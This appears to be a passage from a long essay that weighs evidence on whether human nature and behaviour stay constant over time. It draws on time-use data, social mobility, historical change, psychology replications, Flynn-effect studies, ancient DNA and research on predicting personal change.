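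Taylor, Morris and Speroni report in *America is becoming a nation of homebodies* that Americans' daily travel time, excluding flights, fell from 77 minutes in 2003 to 69 in 2019, and then to 54 in the pandemic year of 2021. In 2023 it was still far below the 2019 level. Only about a quarter of the reduction came from less commuting. The drop from 2003 to 2021 was 30 percent, though both 77 and 54 minutes could pass for "about an hour".

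### How the world spends its day

Travel takes about the same amount of time in rich and poor countries, as do several other activities. In *The global human day*, Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) estimated how all people, including children, spend their time. They combined time-use surveys from 58 countries with employment statistics from 139, and sorted activities by purpose, so that cooking at home and cooking in a restaurant count as the same activity.

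The average person spends about nine hours a day in bed. Meals take 1.6 hours, washing and grooming 1.1, preparing food 0.9 and getting from place to place 0.9. The time spent on these four activities doesn't vary consistently with national income, and together they fill 30 percent of waking life. By contrast, growing and collecting food takes more than an hour a day per person in the poorest countries and less than five minutes in the richest, where people spend most of the time saved on leisure, socializing and screens.

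This is good evidence that wealth does not reduce the time people spend eating. It is only indirect evidence about the past, because the researchers compared countries between 2000 and 2019, and a poor country today differs from a rich country in 1850. Farmers in Malawi, for example, may have mobile phones and vaccinated children. The categories are also very wide. The largest after sleep, at 4.6 hours, includes reading, gossiping, watching television, playing computer games and doing nothing, so a society could replace all its conversation with video and the total would not change.

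### Family rank in England since 1600

The inheritance of social position is much less bodily than eating or washing, but the economic historian Gregory Clark has claimed that it is constant too. In *The inheritance of social status* (2023), he used family trees of 422,374 people with rare surnames, born in England between 1600 and 2022. He compared relatives as distant as fourth cousins by occupation, education, literacy, house value and other measures.

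In the modern data, the correlation between siblings' house values is 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For first cousins it is 0.21, and for fourth cousins it is still 0.08. Clark found that each step outwards in the family tree multiplies the correlation by about 0.79. First cousins are two steps further apart than siblings, so their correlation should be 0.34 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.21, which matches the data. He found about the same multiplier for every measure and every period. Half the English population was illiterate in 1800, and primary school became compulsory only in 1880, but he concludes that mass schooling and public welfare did not raise the underlying rate of social mobility.

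Genes would also produce this pattern if husbands and wives were strongly alike in the relevant ones, though Clark grants that his data cannot prove a genetic cause. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed the data and objected that families pass down money, homes and knowledge along the same lines of descent as genes. Across kinds of relative, similarity in fathers' wealth almost perfectly predicted similarity in occupation. Clark had also used the same people in many pairs. One set of 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins contained only 1,878 individuals.

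The cause matters less to the constancy argument than whether anything stayed constant. Clark's own figures show that parents and children became less alike. The correlation between parent and child in higher education fell from 0.54 for people born between 1780 and 1859 to 0.37 for those born between 1860 and 1919. In occupation, it fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The multiplier can still stay at 0.79, because it describes how fast family resemblance fades as relatives become more distant, not how strong it is to begin with. Benning and colleagues found that parent–child correlations, the usual measure of mobility, generally fell over time. English families did keep some of their rank across centuries of upheaval, but the claim that mobility never changed looks wrong.

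Even if every family kept the same social rank, a record of those ranks would leave out most of what changed in their lives. A clerk's descendants might have ranked slightly above average in both 1820 and 2020, but only those living in 2020 could expect all their children to grow up.

### What changed over the same centuries

Around 1800, roughly four in ten of the world's children died before their fifth birthday. Today fewer than four in a hundred do. Women then had about six children on average, and now have between two and three. If each death were independent, a couple with six children in 1800 had a 95 percent chance of losing at least one before age five, while a couple with two today has a chance of about 8 percent. The true figures are somewhat lower because deaths cluster in certain families. Parents' love for their children is as old as any motive on Brown's list, but in most of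 the world losing a child is no longer an almost universal experience.

Family size fell as couples became richer, and human nature would have been a poor guide to that change. A forecaster in 1800 who knew that people want children, and feed them better when they can, might reasonably have predicted that richer couples would have more of them. Thomas Malthus expected something close to that.

In 1800 slavery was legal across much of the world, as it had been in most large farming societies. Britain abolished it in most of its colonies from 1834, the United States in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. No state now recognises one person's ownership of another. People still exploit each other when they can get away with it. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or about one person in 300 worldwide.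 In the United States in 1860, one person in eight was legally a slave.

**Women.** A married woman in England could not keep her own earnings until 1870, or own most kinds of property separately from her husband until 1882. As Clark notes, most English universities and professions did not admit women until 1920 or later. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, France in 1944 and Switzerland, at the federal level, in 1971. American banks could legally refuse a woman credit because of her sex until 1974.

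Other patterns between the sexes changed much less. Clark and Cummins (2025), in *Hypergamy reconsidered*, examined more than 33 million English marriages between 1837 and 2021 and found that women never "married up" to any significant degree, because the average bride's father had the same status as the average groom's father throughout. Brown lists women doing more of the childcare as a universal, and women still do more of the care at home, although the laws that once enforced this division have gone. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026), 25 percent of American women look after someone in their household on an average day, for an average of 2.5 hours, compared with 19 percent of men, for 1.9 hours. Averaged over everyone, that is about 38 minutes a day for women and 22 for men.

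**Homicide.** The criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates from old court records put the homicide rate in medieval England at about 20 a year per 100,000 people. It is now about one. Some medieval victims would have survived with modern surgery, but most of the decline came before 1800, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound. Medieval population figures are uncertain too, though hardly by a factor of twenty. Anger and revenge are universal, and the same capacity for them has evidently been compatible with very different numbers of bodies. (These figures leave out wars.)

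Americans now spend less time together. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that the average time fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over twenty years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. Those surveys began only in 2003, but a researcher writing for the World Economic Forum (2019) analysed answers dating back to the 1970s from 8.2 million American teenagers, and concluded that today's teenagers socialise with friends in fundamentally different ways. Macmillan Learning's *1.7 Million Unspoken Words* adds that the number of single-person households in America has doubled since 1960.

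This last trend counts against Pinker's expectation that the pleasure of company would limit the use of electronic substitutes. He could reply that people who spend less time with friends, such as lonely teenagers, still want company. That may well be right, but then his claim about human nature is much less useful for predicting how people will spend an evening.

### Whether energy shapes values

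If motives stay the same while morals change this much, something other than motives must be changing the morals. The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris proposed an explanation in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He begins with an old man he met in a Greek village in 1982. The man was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, he said she didn't have a donkey.

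Morris thinks that people everywhere care about fairness, love, loyalty and preventing harm, but that what they count as fair depends on how their society gets its energy. He estimates that a forager at the end of the ice age used perhaps 4,000 kilocalories a day, counting fuel and tools as well as food. People in the richest farming societies used about 30,000, and Westerners in 2000 used about 230,000. Foragers share food and move around, so they tend to resist anyone who claims to be in charge, though they tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming rewards people who can organise heavy labour and defend land, so farming societies came to approve of kings, masters and obedient wives. An industrial economy depends on mobile, educated workers and customers, and the societies that did best in it came to favour democracy, free labour and equality between the sexes.

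Morris sums up the pattern as "each age gets the thought it needs," and it comes about through competition. Groups whose values suit their source of energy grow, conquer or attract imitators, and the others fall behind. This can happen without anyone choosing values for their usefulness.

Four critics answered him in the same book. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and asked whether moral beliefs could still influence people who saw them as mere aids to an energy system. The historian of China Jonathan Spence asked what life had been like for the people in such broad categories. The classicist Richard Seaford thought the slogan was itself ideology. A hierarchy can benefit landlords without being something the age needs. The novelist Margaret Atwood wondered which values would survive if the energy ran out.

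Morris's theory fits the historical record well on average but poorly in some important cases. More than 30,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Sungir in Russia buried children with thousands of carefully drilled beads, which suggests that rank was inherited. Athens relied on farm energy, but its male citizens ran a democracy (and kept slaves). Coal-powered mills in Lancashire made slavery in the American South more profitable for decades before it ended, and twentieth-century dictators ran forced-labour camps in economies powered by fossil fuels. Morris can explain such cases as variation that competition later removed, but if exceptions can last for generations, the theory is of little help in forecasting within one lifetime.

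If Morris is even half right, a familiar future is less likely. Concern for fairness would survive a new source of energy, but ideas about who deserves what could change as much as they did when societies moved from farming to industry. Morris dismisses the idea of a future in which people are the same as today except that they own personal spaceships.

### One household at three dates

A white family of modest means in an Ohio town is a useful example of how these trends came together in one home. The setting is based on national averages, mostly from the census.

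| United States | 1870 | 1940 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per household | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | about 175 | 47 | 5 |
| Homes with electric light | none | about four in five | nearly all |
| Homes with running water | few | about seven in ten | nearly all |
| Women in paid work | about 15% | about 27% | about 56% |

In 1870 the family lit its home with kerosene and cooked on a wood or coal stove. The wife carried in all the water by bucket and carried most of it out again. In 1940 the house had taps, light bulbs, a bathroom, a radio and probably a car outside. By 2020 everyone in the family had a smartphone, and office work was done in the spare bedroom because of a pandemic.

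Now suppose that an adult from the 1870 household visits in 1940, and one from 1940 visits in 2020.

| How soon the visitor understands | From 1870, visiting 1940 | From 1940, visiting 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Supper, grace before it, a quarrel about money, a newspaper report that the Germans have beaten France | The kitchen, the bathroom, the car, and the face masks, which the visitor remembers from 1918 |
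| After an explanation | The telephone and radio (the visitor knows the telegraph), the refrigerator, the car, the wife's vote | The video call, the microwave, the contraceptive pill, the wife's higher salary |
| Slowly, if at all | Why a strong boy of sixteen is still at school, why milk has to be pasteurised, why nobody expects the baby to die | Why the two women next door are married to each other, why a grandson lives alone by choice, why anyone would film their lunch for strangers |

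Another historian would sort some entries differently, but the two visits seem to differ in kind. Between 1870 and 1940 the house itself changed most, which fits what Gordon and McCarthy said about those decades. A visitor from 1940 could cook dinner in the house of 2020 without much help, but would have more trouble with the conversation.

The comparison also depends on the family. In a Black family in Mississippi in 1870, the adults had been born into slavery and the men had just gained the right to vote. By 1940 the state had taken that vote away in practice, and the family's house probably still had no electricity. A visitor from 1870 to 1940 would have been less surprised by the machines than the Ohio visitor was, and would have understood the loss of rights all too easily.

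Someone who was eight in 1870 and lived to seventy-eight lived through the changes between 1870 and 1940. Such people mostly managed, because the changes came one at a time. Their experience is some evidence that people can adapt to new technology. But because a telephone is far easier to understand than to predict, it is very little evidence that people can foresee such changes.

### Old letters and vague wants

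Popular versions of the constancy argument often rely on old documents that sound modern. In about 1750 BCE a Babylonian customer named Nanni sent the merchant Ea-nasir a furious complaint about the quality of his copper. Around 100 CE an officer's wife near Hadrian's Wall invited a friend to her birthday party. Such letters are moving, and they are evidence that people in ancient times felt irritation and friendship.

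The surviving records of daily life are a selected sample. Few people could write or pay a scribe, only some of what they wrote survived, and translators chose part of that. Readers now share the pieces that seem familiar. Babylonian scribes also left thousands of tablets about omens, many of them on how to read the future in a sheep's liver, but readers rarely share those as evidence that people never change.

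Selective quotation can hide differences between past and present, as a letter from Roman Egypt shows. In 1 BCE a worker named Hilarion wrote from Alexandria to his pregnant wife, Alis. He tells her not to worry, promises to send money when he is paid, begs her to look after their little one and asks how she could think he would forget her. He also tells her to let the new baby live if it is a boy and to throw it out if it is a girl. Hilarion was affectionate, but he took for granted something that most readers today find unthinkable. A reader shown only the tender lines could wrongly conclude that husbands have always been the same.

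Statements such as "people want status and love" are weak in a different way because, like "wanting company", they are too general for any known society to contradict. People have won status by taking heads, owning cattle, fasting, publishing papers and collecting followers online. Someone told in 1870 that Americans in 2020 would want status could not have worked out how they would pursue it. Brown, defending universals, makes the same point when he says that the mind has a few goals, which people may reach by a potentially infinite variety of means. This reconciles a common human nature with endless cultural variety, but it is little help in predicting which variety comes next.

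His conditional universals are more useful because they have the form "if this, then that". For example, if a culture prefers one hand over the other, it prefers the right. A forecaster can learn something from a rule like this, or from any constant with a number in it, because it can turn out to be false.

How far constancy holds therefore depends on how closely one describes the behaviour.

| | Holds nearly everywhere | Measurable, and only roughly stable | Changes with the society |
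|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | People like to go out and to come home | National averages of 0.8 to 1.8 hours a day | Walking, driving or working at home |
| Status | People compete for standing | Parents pass some of it on, though less than they used to in England | Who may compete, and for what |
| Family | Parents love their children, and women do more of the care | American women's care time is about 1.7 times men's | Number of children, property, divorce, who may marry |
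| Violence | People get angry and take revenge | Nothing stable: English homicide fell about twentyfold | Feuds, duels, courts and police |

Claims in the left-hand column are safe but predict almost nothing, and most of what a visitor would notice belongs in the right-hand column. The middle column is the useful one for forecasting. A planner in 1900 who trusted Marchetti's hour could have predicted that faster trams would make Berlin wider instead of giving Berliners more time at home. But the planner could not have used it to predict that women would one day fill half the seats, or that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35 percent of employed Americans would do at least some of their work at home on the days they worked.

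## What repeated measurements show about the human mind

Psychologists can look for changes in the mind more directly than historians can, by giving the same task to people in different decades. These comparisons go back only about 140 years, and few tasks stayed exactly the same for that long. But they can disprove the constancy argument, which a list of universals can't do.

### Obedience, conformity and cooperation

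In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked members of the public in Connecticut to give electric shocks to a man in another room whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Each mistake raised the voltage by 15 volts, up to 450, and if participants hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. In one version, Experiment 5, the actor mentioned a heart condition and first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Of the 40 participants, 33 continued past that point and 26 went all the way to 450 volts.

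American ethics boards no longer allow full repeats of Milgram's obedience experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts. Of Milgram's participants who passed that point, 79 percent had continued to the maximum of 450 volts, so the number willing to pass it roughly indicates how many would have finished. In 2006, 28 of the 40 people in Burger's main condition were ready to continue, or 70 percent, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's participants. If 79 percent of those 28 had finished, about 55 percent of the 40 would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65 percent of Milgram's participants. Another 30 people first watched someone else refuse, and they obeyed almost as often.

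Burger concluded that obedience was only slightly lower than in Milgram's day. But with 40 people in each experiment, the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 30 percentage points to a small rise. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's assistant, also questioned how far Burger had replicated the original experiment. Burger had excluded anyone a clinician thought vulnerable, and he stopped before the stage at which Milgram's participants suffered most. A Polish team led by Dariusz Dolinski found more obedience than Milgram had, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, but they used weaker shocks.

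Experiments on conformity show that a single repeat can mislead. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Behavioral Scientist reports that repeats in the 1980s found almost no conformity, which made Asch's result look like a product of the 1950s. But one of the best-known repeats used British engineering students, who may have been unusually confident in judging lengths. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland, and participants gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, close to Asch's figure.

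Cooperation among strangers in US experiments rose slightly between 1956 and 2017. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 studies from those years, with 63,342 participants. All the studies used games in which each player earns most by being selfish but the group earns most if everyone cooperates. Many social scientists had expected cooperation to fall, because other evidence suggested that American community life was weakening.

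The rise is small enough to count as rough constancy. According to the study's *Supplementary Materials*, the year explains about 2 percent of the variation in cooperation. If 45 percent of players had cooperated in 1956, a trend of this size would have raised that to about 54 percent by 2017. When the researchers allowed the trend to change slope once, they found a rise until 1999 and no change afterwards. When they allowed it to change slope more often, they found no clear rise or fall in any period. Nearly all the samples were college students, who were a much more select group in 1956. The rules of the game mattered far more than the decade. Letting players talk to each other raised cooperation by about as much as a century of the trend would.

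*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 254 studies between 1999 and 2019 and found that cooperation rose more in China, and in less time. Since cooperation changed at different speeds in the two countries, it probably depends on what is happening in each.

Americans' trust in strangers, by contrast, fell. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, 46 percent said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, and 34 percent said so in 2018. The findings on cooperation and trust can both be right, since people may cooperate as readily as ever while expecting less of everyone else. So even in a trait as narrow as how people deal with strangers, one part can hold steady while another shifts within a lifetime.

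### The rise in intelligence-test scores

The largest change that psychologists have measured is in intelligence test scores. Test makers set the average score of a reference group at 100 and adjust the scale so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that each generation scored higher than the last against the same reference group, a rise now called the Flynn effect.

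*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled IQ test results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by an average of 2.8 points per decade. Scores on "fluid" tests, which need reasoning but little knowledge (such as continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8), rose about twice as fast as scores on "crystallized" tests of vocabulary and facts. The rate also varied a great deal over time.

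| Fluid tests | Points per decade | Crystallized tests | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 9.3 | 1912–1937 | 2.6 |
| 1935–1938 | 5.8 | 1937–1948 | 0.4 |
| 1938–1952 | 2.0 | 1948–1962 | 3.6 |
| 1952–1985 | 4.3 | 1962–1987 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

The total gain in IQ over the century is close to 30 points. Taken literally, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, low enough for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But people in 1909 ran railways and argued about relativity, so a difference in scores across a century can't mean the same thing as a difference between two people of the same age today.

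Flynn thought that schools and modern jobs had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories and to reason about things they had never seen. A child in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Central Asian peasants that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Some replied that they had never been there and could speak only about what they had seen. They reasoned well about their own farms but didn't treat a stranger's statement as a premise, which schoolchildren practise doing for years.

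Psychologists can check whether a test measures the same ability in two generations. If it does, people with the same total score should have the same chance of getting each question right, whenever they were born. In *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014), Fox and Mitchum predicted that this would not hold for tests in which people continue a series of letters or words, because later generations approach such problems more abstractly. They compared people of the same age from different generations and found that it did not hold. Part of the Flynn effect is therefore a real change in how people think, but the number of points gained is a poor measure of that change.

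Some of these gains have since reversed. A review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, found falling scores in seven European countries. The best evidence on the cause comes from Norway, where the army tests nearly all young men. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) followed men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose at first and then fell among those born after 1975, as they explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019).

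Researchers compared brothers to test two popular explanations for the fall in Norwegian intelligence scores, that less intelligent parents were having more children and that immigration had lowered the average. Either would change the mix of families but would not make younger brothers score lower than older ones with the same parents. The earlier rise and the later fall both appeared between brothers, so something in the environment, rather than genes, must have caused them. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the environment changed.

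Researchers also disagree about whether the fall in scores reflects a loss of ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reviews work on the Norwegian decline, which was sharpest in arithmetic and vocabulary. Some researchers blame calculators and outdated word lists, and a recent study suggests that changes in the tests and in what people specialise in explain more than any general decline. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018, while the link between doing well on one kind of test and doing well on others weakened. That also fits a population that is becoming more specialised.

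German data provide stronger evidence of a decline. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects* reports that students' scores on reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points between 2012 and 2022. The researchers checked that the test measured the same thing throughout, and most of the fall came before 2018, too early for the pandemic to have caused it.

### Minds as products of their period

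The Flynn effect covers a century, which historical psychologists think is a small sample of how much minds have changed over thousands of years. Muthukrishna, Henrich and Slingerland argue in *Psychology as a Historical Science* (2021) that people learn much of their psychology from earlier generations, as they learn a language. Children copy successful people and majorities without needing to know why a custom works, and useful customs accumulate. Children also copy ideas of fairness, patience about the future and confidence in their own judgement. Learning can even override a reflex. In many countries, people learn to enjoy the pain of eating chili peppers, which evolved a chemical that hurts mammals.

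If minds are partly learned, people in the past could have thought as differently from us as people in a distant foreign society do now. Most psychological experiments have used people from rich, industrial, Western countries, so psychologists could easily mistake the habits of one period for human nature. Muthukrishna and colleagues give colour words as an example. Factories produce objects that differ only in colour, which gives people a reason to name more shades. Even within the past fifty years, Western children have begun to learn colour words at earlier ages.

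Learning to read changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned literate and illiterate adults and found that learning to read builds a strong response to written words in one area of the visual cortex, even in people who learn as adults. Roughly one adult in eight could read in 1820, against almost nine in ten today, so within two centuries most of humanity acquired a way of processing what they see that most of their ancestors lacked. The brain could always learn to do this, so the underlying capacity arguably never changed, but someone who knew about that capacity in 1820 could not have deduced that nearly everyone would come to use it.

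The most ambitious claim in the field is that the medieval Catholic Church's marriage rules helped to make Westerners individualistic and trusting. Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues made this claim in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019). From about the sixth century, the Western Church banned marriage between cousins, and by the eleventh it had extended the ban to sixth cousins. The researchers argued that families could then no longer bind themselves into clans through repeated marriages. With fewer relatives to rely on, in their account, people had to find partners, employers and allies among strangers, and parents began to value independence more than obedience to elders.

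The researchers estimated how many centuries the ancestors of each country's people had spent under the Western Church before 1500, and how tight family ties had traditionally been. They compared these estimates with 24 present-day psychological measures, including surveys of trust and conformity, blood donation rates, and the parking tickets that UN diplomats left unpaid while they were immune from fines. Populations with longer exposure to the Church had looser family ties and were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. Similar patterns appeared among regions of the same European country, and among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different ones.

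These results are much weaker evidence of change than a repeated test, because all 24 measures come from people living in recent times. Nobody knows how much a farmer near Milan trusted strangers in the year 500. The areas under the Western Church were also broadly those that later had early printing, mass schooling and industrial wealth, and any of these could have produced the same geographic pattern. Comparing immigrants' children removes the effect of the country they live in, but their parents may have passed on many things besides a tradition about marrying cousins.

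Such studies also have a statistical problem, because neighbouring countries resemble each other in almost everything. If France, Belgium and the Netherlands all have trusting citizens and a long Catholic history, then as evidence they are closer to one case than three. The economist Morgan Kelly re-examined more than two dozen well-known papers that link modern outcomes to the distant past. He replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the papers, the random numbers often fitted the modern outcome better than the real history did. Schulz's comparisons within countries reduce this problem but don't remove it, because neighbouring regions resemble each other too.

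Trust has also changed too quickly for such old marriage rules to be the main cause. In 1979, 47 percent of Danes said that most people can be trusted, and in 2009, 79 percent did. Sweden became Christian several centuries after most of Italy, yet Swedes are far more trusting than Italians. Marriage rules may have been one of many influences, but the general claim that history shapes minds has better support than this example.

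### What ancient DNA adds

Pinker expected minds to be much the same in the year 3000 because natural selection works slowly. Geneticists can now check how fast selection has worked using DNA from old skeletons.

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They looked for genetic variants that steadily became more or less common, after allowing for migration and kinship. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted in the past ten thousand years, compared with at most 21 in any previous single study of this kind.

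Some of these changes were large. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 percent of gene copies in 4,000 years, presumably because it gave some protection against infection. The variant for blood type B rose from roughly zero to 10 percent in 6,000 years. But selection in a consistent direction caused only about 2 percent of all changes in how common variants were. The rest came from migration, chance, and selection that kept changing direction or removed harmful variants.

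Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, connects these results with his 2007 work, which suggested that selection had accelerated over the past 40,000 years. Farming brought new diets and diseases, and a larger population produces more mutations, a few of which are useful. Human biology has therefore been less constant than the simplest version of Pinker's argument assumes. But most of the clearest cases concern immunity, diet and skin colour, so it doesn't follow that minds changed as well.

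Geneticists study mental traits using polygenic scores. To calculate them, they find thousands of genetic variants that are slightly more common in living people with the trait, then add them up, giving more weight to those with a stronger link. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for ancient people. Over ten thousand years, the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of spread within a population), the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74.

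This is slow, even on a very generous reading. If the first of these scores were the same thing as IQ, 0.74 standard deviations would be about 11 points in ten thousand years, or a tenth of a point per century. Test scores rose by about 28 points in the last century, roughly 250 times as fast. Most of the genetic change also happened more than 2,000 years ago, so it can't have contributed much to anything in modern history.

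The scores are hard to interpret. Bronze Age herders had no schools or intelligence tests, so selection must have acted on something else involving some of the same variants. Akbari and colleagues could not identify it, but it may have been metabolism, because the variants linked to more schooling overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Hawks adds that the variants in a score are often only markers located near the variants that affect the trait, and the two may not have been inherited together in ancient populations as they are in living ones.

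Mixing between populations can also produce a false trend. Akbari's group found an overwhelming change in the score for height, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. An earlier study of more than 1,600 ancient genomes, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, traced the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry rather than selection. The schooling result is more robust, because the trend also appeared when the group weighted the variants using data from East Asians, whose ancestry differs in unrelated ways. It appeared more faintly with data from comparisons within families.

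Other mental traits show no trend. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, based on 3,244 ancient people, found that a score for general cognition rose over about the past 19,000 years, while a part of that score linked to language did not change. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia in 15,000 years.

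### Which parts of the mind have moved

Memory is the best example of a stable ability. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much he had forgotten after intervals from twenty minutes to a month. In 2015 Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the procedure, with Dros as the only subject, and found a very similar pattern of forgetting. Each study tested only one person, but results from larger samples agree fairly well. Gilles Gignac collected 85 years of results on how many digits adults can repeat after hearing them once. The average stayed between six and seven, while scores on tests of fluid intelligence rose by 30 points or more. A later analysis found small gains on simple recall and small losses on harder memory tasks, but these changes were much smaller than the rise in fluid intelligence scores.

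Hardly any repeated measurements of basic emotions and motives exist, so the case for their stability depends mostly on their presence in every known society. Old texts add a little evidence. In 2024 a team led from Finland studied a million words of Akkadian, written between 934 and 612 BCE, to see which parts of the body the scribes connected with each emotion. The scribes connected love with much the same parts as people do in modern surveys, but they connected anger with the feet and happiness with the liver. These may only be figures of speech, like a modern "broken heart", so they are better evidence that Assyrians had these emotions than that they felt them in the same way.

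Stories provide similar evidence about social reasoning, the ability to work out what other people know and want. In Genesis, Jacob deceives his blind father, Isaac, by covering his hands with goatskin so they feel like his brother's. People can follow the plot only if they keep track of what Isaac wrongly believes, and they have done so for well over two thousand years. This shows only that the ability existed, not how good people were at it.

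Abstract reasoning, trust in strangers and ideas about how to treat other people have all changed within one or two generations, and the first two have both risen and fallen. All three depend heavily on what children learn, which schools, laws and technology can change far faster than selection can change genes. A forecaster can reasonably assume that people in 2080 will forget a list of syllables about as quickly as Ebbinghaus did, but has much less reason to assume that they will trust each other as much as people do now. Trust in Denmark, for example, rose by 32 percentage points in thirty years.

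## What experiments show about imagining change

A future can be unimaginable because it will be very strange, or because people are bad at imagining any change. Psychologists can test the second possibility now. They ask people to extend a curve whose next values are known, or to predict something about themselves that researchers can check with a later survey. People make several kinds of mistake in these tests, not all in the same direction.

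### Expecting to stay the same

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people remembered changing a good deal and expected to change much less. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion because people seemed to think they had finally become who they would always be.

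In the largest of their samples, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some, chosen at random, then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest answered as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older (30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, for example), since both describe the same decade of life. Two more samples gave similar results for values and preferences, such as a favourite food or hobby.

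A last, much smaller experiment measured the financial cost of the illusion. People offered 61 percent more to see their current favourite band in ten years than others offered to see, next week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubted that this was a fair comparison, because people know what has become of their old favourite, which may have got worse since.

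Jarrett's main objection was that the study relied on people's memories of how much they had changed rather than measuring it. If people exaggerate their past change, their modest predictions could be correct. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this using MIDUS, an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the agreement between the two measurements was 0.52. In their own sample, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change, though the two samples had answered different questionnaires.

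The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby described on the website Big Think. A person can expect to change and still be right to predict no change in any particular thing. Suppose that each of five preferences has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each is "the same", yet the chance that at least one will change is 83 percent. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer, because they had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking for details, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. But they had no measure of real change to compare with these answers, so the doubt about memory applies here too.

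### Lifts that go up and down

The obvious remedy is to ask people for predictions and compare them with what happens later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with later rounds of the same MIDUS survey, which had asked 2,390 adults three times, about nine years apart, to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In the middle round, participants also rated their lives ten years earlier and predicted how they would rate them ten years later.

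Average satisfaction barely changed, from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94. Younger and middle-aged people had expected their lives to improve, and the oldest group had expected theirs to get worse. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change, which is the opposite of the illusion.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that an average can stay flat while individuals change a lot, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper stays about the same while each lift goes up and down. When they measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction, they found that people had predicted too little change, especially between their early forties and early seventies.

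In their rejoinder, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) repeated this calculation and got the same result. On average, people had predicted a change of 0.82 points in either direction and experienced a change of 0.97. But Busseri and Harris thought the direction of change mattered, and they also counted how many people had predicted accurately. Ignoring direction, 36 percent of people had expected too little change, 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much.

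So the two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about how to describe them. Busseri and Harris could say that 64 percent of people were accurate or expected too much change, but it is equally true that 74 percent were accurate or expected too little. The count leans slightly towards the illusion, but "people underestimate how much they will change" describes the sample poorly, because nearly two thirds did not.

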